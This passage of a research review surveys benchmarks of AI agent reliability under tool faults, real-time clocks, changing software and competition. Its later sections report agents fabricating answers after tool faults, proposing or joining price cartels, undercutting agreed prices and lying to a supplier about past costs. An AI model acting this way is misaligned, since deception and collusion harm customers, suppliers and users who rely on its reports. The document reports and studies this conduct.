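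For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the beginning or the end. This may be because agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left near the end, whereas in the middle they tend to fit new information into the plan they have already made.

### Harmful noise is not typical noise

Wang and colleagues tuned the noise to cause failures, so the 20.8% loss does not estimate what an operator would lose in practice. They used logs to identify which problems occur, but the optimisation set their severity. The loss in practice also depends on how often the problems occur, as it does with difficult customers.

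*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies incidental faults, such as timeouts and malformed responses, and excludes attacks. Its robustness score is 1 minus the relative drop in performance under these faults, capped at 1. The score depends on which faults the researchers choose and how often they inject them.

Another approach is to test agents on real services and let faults occur naturally. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that runs tasks on production servers, where agents encounter real rate limits and format mismatches. These faults occur with realistic frequency, at least for those servers, but researchers can't turn them off to see how the same agent would have done without them.

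### Whether extended reasoning protects an agent

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are "not closely related". In most of their settings, models that reason at length before acting kept a smaller share of their original scores than models that don't. Based on the models' written reasoning, the researchers argue that these models often mistake noise for a meaningful clue and build an elaborate explanation around it.

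That comparison mixes different models. The main results also include eight pairs in which the same model, or a close relative, ran with and without extended reasoning. Adding tool noise to τ²-bench lowered scores by an average of 22.9 points both with and without reasoning. Because the reasoning versions started with higher scores, their relative loss was slightly smaller, at 33% compared with 37%. It was smaller in six of the eight pairs. On the search questions, the relative loss was about 21% with or without reasoning.

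Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three models. The reasoning versions were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat a faulty result as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change what they did next. Both versions recovered about equally often. Extended reasoning can therefore raise an agent's score whether or not faults occur, but neither study shows that it reliably reduces the damage faults cause.

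### Web pages that fail to load

Agents that browse the web depend on networks, servers and scripts, any of which can fail. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) injects such failures with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy decrypts the traffic, changes some of the responses and re-encrypts them. Because it works on network traffic, researchers can add it to an existing benchmark without changing the code of the agent or the websites. They can choose which pages to disrupt and how often, such as on only the first visit or on every third one.

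The main tests used three failures. A network error delays the page by 10 seconds and then shows an error message in its place. A server error returns the code 500. A JavaScript failure delays the scripts that make a page work, so buttons don't respond or images are missing. In all three cases, a person would usually reload the page.

Kara and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a different harness for each benchmark. They used WebArena and REAL, which run on replicas of websites, and the 643 tasks of WebVoyager, which run on 15 live sites such as Amazon and Wikipedia. They then repeated the tests for network and server errors, this time adding an instruction telling the agent to reload the page after a temporary error.

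| Condition | WebArena (%) | REAL (%) | WebVoyager (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Network error, told to reload | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30 |
| Server error, told to reload | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41 |

The paper's text gives a much smaller gain of 0.25% for WebVoyager after server errors, but this doesn't match the scores of 30% and 41% in its full results.

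On WebArena, the agent mostly gave up when it encountered network errors, taking about 3 steps per task compared with 13 normally. On REAL, the instruction to reload made it persist, raising the average from 6 steps to 19, but it solved four of the 112 tasks, compared with five without the instruction.

The large recovery on WebVoyager may have come more from correcting a flaw in the harness than from correcting a weakness in the model. The harness sends the agent to Google when a page fails, which helps if one site is down but not if the connection is down. The added instruction told the agent to reload "rather than using Google".

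JavaScript failures also affected the harnesses differently. On WebArena and REAL, which control the browser with Playwright, delays of more than 5 seconds noticeably lowered success. The WebVoyager agent, which uses Selenium instead, performed worse only when delays exceeded 30 seconds.

The same proxy can also insert hostile content. In another test, it added a pop-up offering free bitcoin to the REAL sites. GPT-4o clicked to accept in 109 of 112 tasks, and sometimes continued its original task on the prank website that opened.

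### Newer web agents and lasting obstacles

GPT-4o is now an old model, and it solved few of the WebArena and REAL tasks even without faults. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, though both now have successors. It has 149 tasks on 10 purpose-built websites. Its scores are the percentage of checkpoints an agent passes, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly, so they can't be compared with the success rates in WAREX.

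In one condition, each click or text entry has a 35% chance of doing nothing. In another, pop-ups interrupt the task. Two more conditions replace some single clicks with double clicks, one with a notice on the page and one without.

| Agent | Clean (%) | Failed actions (%) | Pop-ups (%) | Double click, notice (%) | Double click, no notice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
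| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 45.5 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 47.7 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Agents coped fairly well with actions that sometimes failed, probably because trying again usually works. At a 35% failure rate, an action fails three times in a row only about 4% of the time. They did much worse when repeating the action could never work, even if the page showed what to do instead.

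The 100-step limit explains part of the damage. When pages required a double click without saying so, GPT-5.2 used an average of 96 steps per task, so it must often have reached the limit. The human participants, computer science graduate students, needed about 8 steps.

Most tests use temporary faults. *AgentHeal* (2026) criticizes WAREX, StressWeb and AgentNoiseBench for this, and instead uses barriers that waiting or retrying won't clear, such as login walls, paywalls and removed pages. The agent has to give up on the blocked page and find the same information elsewhere. *RealGUINoise* (2026) includes a retry button that always leads back to the same error. An agent that has learned to reload after every error would do well in WAREX but could get stuck here. The right response depends on whether the fault is temporary, which the agent can't always tell from the error message.

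### Errors that look like normal output

An agent can notice an explicit error message more easily than a wrong number in the right format. Kraishan's agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. Some of that 58.8% was not true detection, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs, in which the call had succeeded.

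These figures come from a language model that read what the agent wrote next. The model agreed with a human coder on 86% of cases. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They detected 60.6% of wrong values without this instruction and 59.6% with it, so it didn't help. Unlike the instruction to reload a page, it didn't specify what the agent should look for or do.

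Wrong values often went unnoticed without clearly lowering the recovery rate, because Kraishan's checker tests only the final state of the system. If an agent misreads an account balance and reports the wrong figure to the user, the run can still pass because the account itself is correct.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examined the answers that agents give after a fault. Four agents attempted 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line, with nine types of fault injected over 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, they recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Partial data led to these fabricated answers in up to 38% of runs, while agents that were denied access outright usually admitted that they had failed.

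Kaynar and colleagues reduced the problem with a separate monitor, which compares the agent's work with the tools' output and flags errors for the agent to correct. With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Such a monitor can catch an agent that fills in missing data. It would be less likely to catch a false value returned by a tool, unless another tool's output contradicts that value.

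*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) lets developers reproduce such failures. It records what an agent's real tools return, then runs the agent again with one response altered by one of 12 faults. It replays the recorded responses as long as the agent makes the same calls, so a developer can test a fix against the same fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong output rather than crashing.

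### A benchmark with flaws from the start

Fault injection works only where there is something to intercept. In some real tasks, the trouble is that nobody has told the agent which tool to use, or that the data files were a mess to begin with. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGym2*, built a new benchmark around such problems. Its 437 tasks fall into three groups:

- In 182 tool-use tasks, the agent has general tools for browsing, running code and reading files, and may have to find more specialised ones itself. To forecast China's GDP, for example, it has to discover the World Bank's online data service.
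- In 57 data-analysis tasks, it has to clean a dataset before analysing it.
- In 198 search tasks, the question is vague, and in 84 of these it also contains false details, like those of someone who half remembers a cartoon.

Fifteen models, most of them from 2025, attempted each task three times. GPT-5 had the highest average score at 46.2%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 37.2% and the open model Nex-N1-671B at 32.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20.7%, and the small Qwen3-8B scored about 4%. A language model compared short answers with a reference, and its judgments matched human checks 98.9% of the time on the outputs of four models.

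In data analysis, cleaning was the main obstacle. One agent deleted every row that was missing the number of doctors, which left one of the tables it had to report on empty. It hadn't looked at the data closely enough to foresee this.

AgentGym2 has no clean version, so a score of 46.2% doesn't by itself show how much of the difficulty comes from realistic flaws and how much from hard questions. Xi and colleagues therefore removed one flaw at a time from subsets of the tasks. They gave the agent the relevant information from the files, supplied the necessary tools, or took the false details out of the question.

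| Flaw | GPT-5, flaw removed (%) | GPT-5, flaw present (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, flaw removed (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, flaw present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information hidden in files | 61.7 | 49.6 | 33.3 | 18.7 |
| Tools not supplied | 53.6 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| False details in question | 48.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 25.0 |

Each flaw lowered scores by 7 to 12 points, but GPT-5 still failed 38% to 52% of the tasks when one flaw was removed. Some of those tasks may have had other flaws, and the remaining failures must come from the difficulty of the work. The drops can't be added because they come from different subsets of tasks.

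Adding faults to an existing benchmark makes it easy to measure how much each fault lowers scores, because there is a fault-free score for comparison, but the tasks are still those of the old benchmark. A new benchmark like AgentGym2 can include work that older ones leave out, such as finding a tool or repairing a dataset, but measuring how much each built-in flaw lowers scores requires removing it. AgentGym2 also gives agents access to the whole internet, so later results may differ because websites have changed.

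### Training agents on noisy tasks

If agents do badly with noise because they have trained only on clean tasks, adding noise to training should help. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Act under Noise* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and training makes the behaviour in its more successful attempts more likely.

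The model makes 64 attempts at each training task. At first all of them are clean. Later, up to half contain user noise, such as vague or changing requests, or tool noise, such as errors and truncated output. Training then compares each attempt only with others of the same kind:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward for the attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, clean or noisy. If all 64 attempts shared one average, clean attempts would look better just because they were easier. When the two groups' success rates come within 5 points of each other, the program makes the noise more frequent and more severe.

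The table compares this method with GSPO, the same reinforcement-learning method trained only on clean tasks. Scores are averages over the six service domains in τ²-bench and VitaBench, and the noisy versions come from AgentNoiseBench.

| Model and training | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 19.3 | 14.9 | 4.5 | 23 |
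| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 28.6 | 22.1 | 6.6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, noisy training | 29.9 | 25.9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 28.7 | 21.5 | 7.2 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 35.9 | 27.5 | 8.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy training | 37.7 | 32.1 | 5.6 | 15 |

Training without noise made both models better at the tasks but hardly changed the share of their performance they lost to noise. Training with noise reduced that share by more than a third and also raised scores on noise-free tasks by 1 to 2 points.

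The drawback of noisy training was longer output. On clean retail tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,900 tokens (pieces of words) per task after noisy training, compared with about 2,000 after clean training. That makes each conversation more expensive and gives customers more to read. On noisy tasks, the model explained more and made fewer tool calls, 11.4 per task instead of 13.7, but on clean tasks the number of calls barely changed.

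Mixing clean and noisy attempts during training was essential. In a test on food-delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 16.0% on noisy tasks and 21.3% on clean ones after training without noise. Adding noise to every attempt lowered those scores to 13.3% and 14.8%, while the full method raised them to 21.5% and 22.3%. The gradual increase in difficulty mattered less, since a fixed level of noise still gave 20.0% and 21.5%.

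The test favours the method somewhat. Several researchers worked on both AgentNoiseBench and the training method, and the kinds of noise in training are nearly the same as those in the test. The models may have learned to handle these particular kinds of noise rather than unreliable tools in general. Chen and colleagues also trained and tested only in simulated environments. Training on some kinds of fault and testing on others, or on services that fail on their own, would show how far the gains carry over.

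## Environments that change during and between tasks

An agent can fail even when every tool works, because its environment has changed since it last checked. During a task, a friend might suggest a new time for a property viewing after the agent has put the old one in the calendar. Another customer might take a cinema seat while the model is still thinking, before the agent clicks on it. Software also changes between tasks. A shop might rename a field in its order records, or retire the tool that an agent used last week to look up past purchases.

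*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls an environment synchronous if it changes only after the agent acts, and real-time if it also changes while the agent reasons. Coding and most computer use are naturally synchronous, so an agent fixing a bug can usually take its time, unlike one bidding in an auction.

### Events in the middle of a task

Gaia2, the phone-assistant benchmark from Froger and colleagues, has unexpected events and a clock that keeps running while the model generates text. Its 800 original scenarios take place on a simulated phone with 12 apps. Each scenario has a graph of events. Annotators set some events for a fixed time and made others depend on an earlier event. For example, a friend might reply only after the agent has written to her. The agent gets notifications of important events but has to look for minor ones itself.

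The checker passes a run only if the agent made every change on an annotated list with the right details. Each change must also fall within its time window, if it has one, and come after any change it depends on. Details such as ID numbers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as messages. On 450 runs labelled by people, the checker's verdict matched the human label 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model alone.

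| Scenario type | Example | GPT-5, high reasoning (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under | 69.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live | 79.6 | 60.6 | 57.7 |
| Ambiguity | Ask about a contradictory or impossible request | 51.9 | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Adaptability | Update the calendar if a friend suggests another time | 40.4 | 42.1 | 17.5 |
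| Time | Order a cab if colleagues haven't replied in three minutes | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Adapt to a reply despite tool errors and irrelevant events | 35.4 | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| Other agents | Search by messaging agents that run the apps | 17.9 | 32.5 | 20.4 |

The adaptability scenarios have no version without events, so their low scores don't show how much the events hurt performance. Froger and colleagues did run the time scenarios both normally and with the model's thinking taking no simulated time. Without the thinking delay, GPT-5's score rose from 0% to 34.4%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. With the clock running normally, more reasoning lowered GPT-5's score on these scenarios from 5.2% at the minimal setting to 2.3% at low and 0% at high, even though its execution score rose from 31.9% to 69.2%. The harness contributed to some failures,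 because it allows only one tool call at a time and some scenarios need several actions at almost the same moment.

These models are now old, and so are the public results. As of June 2026, the newest of the 16 entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, submitted in September 2025, with 23.1% overall. More recent work uses Gaia2 to develop agents. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on it, but with a modified platform and a different judge, so its scores can't be compared with the leaderboard's. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a sub-agent pause mid-task and ask the main agent for a new goal or different tools. Average task success was 9.1% higher, in relative terms, than with the best existing method, but that average also covers research and software tasks, so it doesn't show how much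 the method helps when circumstances change.

### A clock that runs while the model thinks

Several studies from October 2026 test newer models on tasks that run in real time. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) uses 100 small computer games that an agent plays by looking at screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. In one, the agent has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The same game can run at normal speed, run more slowly, or freeze until the agent acts.

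At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra solved 9% of the games at normal speed. It solved 17% when they ran 4 times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when they paused for it. Extra reasoning helped little without extra time, as raising the effort from low to highest added 1 point at normal speed but 17 points with the game paused.

The games are hard for people too, so the 9% needs a human comparison. One author, seeing the games for the first time, solved 9 of 20. Coding agents built the games and checked that each was solvable, but their solutions used internal program data that players can't see.

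*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes more everyday work. It has 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction or booking a seat. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70% of the tasks when they waited for it and 14% when they didn't. Part of that drop depends on how fast the provider's servers happen to be, so Tang and colleagues added a clock that counts the model's output instead. If the model generates n tokens before acting, the environment moves forward by

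Δt = n / κ

where κ is 64 tokens per second in the main tests. A model that generates 640 tokens therefore acts 10 seconds late, however fast its servers are. On this clock, Opus 5 succeeded in 30% of the tasks at high reasoning effort and 44% at low effort. With the environment paused, the order was reversed, with 70% at high effort and 62% at low.

Some failures have causes other than slow answers. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop bookings for two cancelled cruises. It closed both, but an order update then reopened one. Six seconds later, the model received a screen showing this, but it waited and then moved on, so customers could still book a cancelled cruise.

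The web tasks may be stricter than ordinary websites. The 27 people who tried the benchmark succeeded in 7.3% of their web task attempts, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand the web tasks' unfamiliar rules.

A model that does better when the environment pauses for its responses can also do worse when the environment keeps running, so a buyer who relies on paused scores can pick the wrong model. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 on a 100-point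 scale of progress, and Jev averaged 13.5.

One remedy is to do the slow thinking in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev, which raised its average to 24.2. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write code, it wrote scripts that monitored the screen and clicked, and solved 31% of the games at normal speed. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) instead combines quick reactions with longer planning during the game, which worked better than either alone as tasks got harder and time got shorter.

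### Software that changes between tasks

*The World Won't Stay Still* presents ProEvolve, a system that generates successive versions of an environment. It starts with an online shop that has 51 tools and represents the shop as a graph. Each node is a kind of data, such as a user ID or an order number, and each link is a relation or a tool that leads from one kind to another.

A language model then proposes one of three edits to the graph:

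- It adds a capability, such as paying in instalments, with the data and tools this requires.
- It adds a shortcut, such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to everything they have bought.
- It removes tools or data, while keeping another route open where the shop needs one.

The system writes the new version's code from the edited graph and tests it. It discards versions with broken tools, so the next edit starts from a working shop. Planning each edit on the graph helps keep the tools and data consistent. For example, if the shop gains instalment plans, the checkout tools must be able to read them.

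ProEvolve made 50 sequences of changes to a shop environment, each adding a capability, then adding a shortcut, then removing something. The reported total of 200 versions includes the original shop once per sequence, so 150 are new. Of these, 144 had no known tool defects.

Old tasks might be impossible in a new version of the environment, so ProEvolve writes new tasks for each version. It picks a connected part of that version's graph and creates the customers and orders that the task needs. It then walks through that part of the graph, recording what the customer asks at each step and which facts the agent must find. The score is the share of steps at which the agent finds those facts. The agent can find them by any route, so using or ignoring a new shortcut doesn't lower its score.

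| Model | Original shop (%) | Capability added (%) | Shortcut added (%) | Tools or data removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.4 | 64.6 | 77.1 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 62.3 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.9 | 51.7 | 49.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.8 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.7 | 57.2 | 54.3 | 45.3 |

The removals lowered the scores of all five models, now superseded, by 3 to 32 points compared with the version with the shortcut. That version is the better baseline because each version builds on the one before it. The paper instead compares each version with the original shop, and in that comparison Gemini 2.5 Pro's score didn't drop. GPT-5 also made more tool calls, 20.6 per task instead of 14.9, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

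These are not true paired comparisons, because both the software and the tasks differ between versions. A stricter test would include some tasks that an agent can complete in both versions. The table also provides little evidence about adaptation, because these agents had no memory of the earlier shop. Their scores measure how hard each version was for an agent new to it.

A separate test gave agents a record of their work in earlier versions. After the removals, four of the five models did worse with this record than without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell the most, from 45.3% to 33.3%. Written summaries of past work had mixed effects, raising GPT-5's score to 53.0% and lowering Qwen3-235B's to 19.3%. An agent with a memory therefore needs a way to tell when its memories are out of date.

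### Live or frozen environments

Live websites and services provide the most realistic test of how agents handle change. But if an agent's score falls from one month to the next, researchers can't tell whether the agent got worse or the websites got harder, and they can't repeat the earlier test. Using a frozen copy of a website solves both problems, but it also removes the changes that made the live site realistic.

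The same trade-off affects the choice of clock. A clock that follows actual response times shows what a user would experience, but the result can change when a provider upgrades its servers. Counting tokens makes the results of different models easier to compare but hides differences in speed. In Tang and colleagues' tests, GPT-Realtime-2, a model built for fast responses, ranked third of six models when the clock followed response times and fifth when it counted tokens. As a compromise, Froger and colleagues pause the simulation while the model responds, then move the clock forward by the response time, so that outages and rate limits don't spoil a run.

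### Whether to fix the environment or the agent

In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) of Alibaba argue that services should become more deterministic for agents. By this they mean that a service gives consistent answers within a stated period, ranks results by relevance without shuffling them, lets the agent verify each result independently, and responds within a promised time. Many websites instead deliberately shuffle search results, show different users different pages, and try to block automated visitors.

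The paper's main argument is that small uncertainties compound. If a service gives a correct result at each step with probability δ, the chance of getting through k steps is at most δᵏ. The paper's example is a purchase with six steps, from finding suppliers to verifying delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never retries. If the agent instead notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole purchase 94%. Ding and Wang reply that retries help but use up a limited budget. Retrying also won't fix an outdated stock figure, since the second answer will probably be just as wrong.

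The opposite position is that agents have to cope with services as they are. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) criticizes existing test environments because "simulated pages never fail to load" and nothing unexpected happens. A company can redesign its own tools to suit an agent, but not every website the agent visits. Even a service that met all of Ding and Wang's conditions would sell out of products and add new features. A promised response time limits only the service's delay, so a slow model could still miss the end of an auction.

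Ding and Wang may be right about how to build services for agents, and their case is strongest for long purchases. For testing, the case for tolerance is stronger as long as agents work on websites that the agents' operators don't control.

### Replaying the same random events

Tests of how well an agent tolerates an unreliable environment can still be repeatable, because the environment can be unreliable in the same way every time. Ding and Wang distinguish consistency from correctness, since a service that always returns the same wrong price is consistent but incorrect.

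Researchers can make random changes to an environment repeatable with a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of "random" numbers a program produces. To make each tool call fail 10% of the time, for example, the program can draw a number between 0 and 1 for every call and make the call fail if the number is below 0.1. The same seed produces the same numbers, so if the fourth and thirteenth calls failed in one run, they fail in the next. A different seed gives a new pattern of failures. Researchers can compare two agents on the same set of seeds, so that neither gets an easier set, and average over many seeds so that the result doesn't depend on one pattern.

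Aggarwal and Welleck kept the seed fixed when they changed the speed of a game, as did Pan and colleagues. Their agents therefore played the same game at each speed, so the change in score reflects the speed rather than an unlucky layout.

A seed alone doesn't guarantee that two agents face the same situation. If one agent makes an extra search early on, every later call gets a different random number, and the failures occur at different points. Giving each tool its own sequence of numbers reduces this problem. Another solution is to tie events to the clock or to something that must happen in the task, as Gaia2 does. The model's output also varies, so the agent may act differently even when the environment is replayed exactly. To reproduce a run against a live clock, researchers would need to record the response times as well.

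If developers tune an agent on the same fixed seeds that they use to test it, the agent may learn the patterns in those seeds instead of learning to cope with change. Pan and colleagues avoided this by reserving ten test tasks for each type of game and never using them to improve the agent. But new seeds only vary the kinds of change that a designer has thought of. To find other kinds, such as an unexpected website redesign, researchers still have to run agents on live services, even though they can't repeat those tests exactly.

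## Competing agents in the same environment

A competitor reacts to what the agent does, so researchers can't replay its behavior the way they can replay a server error, which happens whatever the agent does. A price cut may win every customer in one market and start a price war in another, depending on who else is selling.

### One price with several outcomes

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in charge of competing vending machines in a simulation. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

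To see the effect of such a cut, suppose there are two sellers and 100 customers a day. Each customer buys one bottle from the cheaper seller, and the customers split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Agent's price | Rival's price | Agent's daily profit | Rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.15 | $2.15 | $32.50 | $32.50 |
| $2.14 | $2.15 | $64.00 | $0 |
| $2.14 | $2.14 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
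| $2.14 | $2.13 | $0 | $63.00 |
| $1.51 | $1.51 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Suppose an agent cuts its price to $2.14 while its rival charges $2.15. The agent earns $64 if the rival stays at $2.15, $32 if the rival matches the cut, and nothing if the rival drops to $2.13. The best price depends on what the rival does, so a benchmark can't check the agent's price against an answer key. Benchmarks in which agents run competing businesses usually score each agent by how much money it makes.

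However, a money score can reward collusion. If the two sellers undercut each other down to $1.51, each earns 50 cents a day. If they agree to stay at $2.15, each earns $32.50 a day, but US and EU competition law prohibits such agreements.

### The same company against different opponents

In *ERPBench*, each agent runs a cereal manufacturer for six rounds of 30 simulated days. In every round it sets prices for 12 products, plans production, buys materials, allocates marketing spending, and manages its cash. These decisions constrain each other. For example, a price cut raises demand, but the company gains little if it hasn't produced enough to meet it. The score is the company's estimated value after the sixth round, based on the dividends it could pay in future.

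Six models attempted the same 100 problems in two conditions. In the Solo condition, each model competed against five firms run by simple programs with fixed rules, such as an aggressive firm and a risk-averse one. In the Arena condition, all six models ran firms in one market. The starting positions, random seeds and harness were the same in both conditions.

| Model | Value, Solo (millions) | Value, Arena (millions) | Change (millions) | Average rank, Solo | Average rank, Arena |
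|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 252.3 | 234.7 | −17.6 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 205.9 | 187.1 | −18.7 | 3.27 | 4.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 186.4 | 194.8 | +8.4 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 181.3 | 188.2 | +6.9 | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 176.8 | 174.0 | −2.8 | 4.58 | 4.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 169.4 | 264.0 | +94.5 | 3.51 | 1.76 |

DeepSeek led against the fixed opponents and Gemini led against the other models. The same model won in both conditions on 21 of the 100 problems. Picking both winners at random from six models would produce the same winner on about 17. The average rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.182, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

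Gemini accounts for most of the change in the averages. It came last on 22% of the problems in Solo and on none in Arena, and it won 35 problems in Arena that DeepSeek had won in Solo. Among the other models, DeepSeek has the highest average value in both conditions and Claude the lowest, and only Qwen moves relative to the others. The changes for GPT-5.5, Doubao and Claude could all be due to chance.

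The 21 matches are harder to interpret, because each model attempted each problem only once per condition. Two Solo runs might also have produced different winners, just as Kraishan's agents often left different results after two runs without faults. Chance can't plausibly explain an average gain as large as Gemini's, but *ERPBench* acknowledges that providers may have changed the models behind their services between runs, which could have contributed.

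Even if the reversal is real, it comes from one set of fixed opponents and one group of six models. *ERPBench* doesn't establish why Gemini gained so much. It recommends that future studies examine whether models follow their rivals' prices, and how capacity, inventory and market share affect the result.

### A vending machine, alone and with neighbours

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the vending-machine tests to study whether agents stay coherent over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made money in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

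Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is the harder successor to *Vending-Bench*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, paying $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may arrive late and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends early if the agent misses the daily fee more than 10 days in a row.

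In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents, usually four, run machines at the same location and share customers. They can see each other's prices and stock, send private emails, and trade money or products. Each agent still gets its own score.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) compared the profits of 12 models when operating alone and in competition. Average profit was 53% lower in competition, at $1,447 compared with $3,076 alone. Nine models earned less in competition and three earned slightly more. The largest drops were among the leading models, which had more profit to lose.

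Competition affected survival less consistently. Five models lasted equally long in both settings, two lasted much longer in the Arena, and the rest went out of business sooner there.

Average profit will probably fall when four machines share the customers who would otherwise use one, even if all four agents make excellent decisions, so the drop in profit doesn't show that agents are bad at competing. Researchers would need to run a reference strategy, such as a simple pricing rule, in place of one agent to show how much more a better agent could have earned.

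Newer models also made less money in competition, but their ranking changed little. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported six solo runs for each of three models, then four Arena games in which the three competed.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27 |
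| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 swapped second and third place, but only $164 separated them in the Arena, which is too little to rank them after four games. Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share of its solo earnings, though with so few runs this may also be chance.

Models also differ in how they treat competitors. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. If Opus 5 earns more than another model in the Arena, part of the difference may come from price fixing.

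Competition doesn't explain all of the misconduct, since agents also deceived suppliers when they ran the only machine. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the reduced amounts.

### What competitors tell each other

Li and colleagues also analysed 2,583 emails between Arena agents, from 20 simulated years and 13 models. They call an email misaligned if it contains a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim, or an attempt to fix prices or divide up customers, even if nobody acts on it. In one attempt to fix prices, Claude Opus 4.6 asked Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. They treat cutting or matching a price without consulting anyone as ordinary competition, and agents may pool their orders to meet a supplier's minimum.

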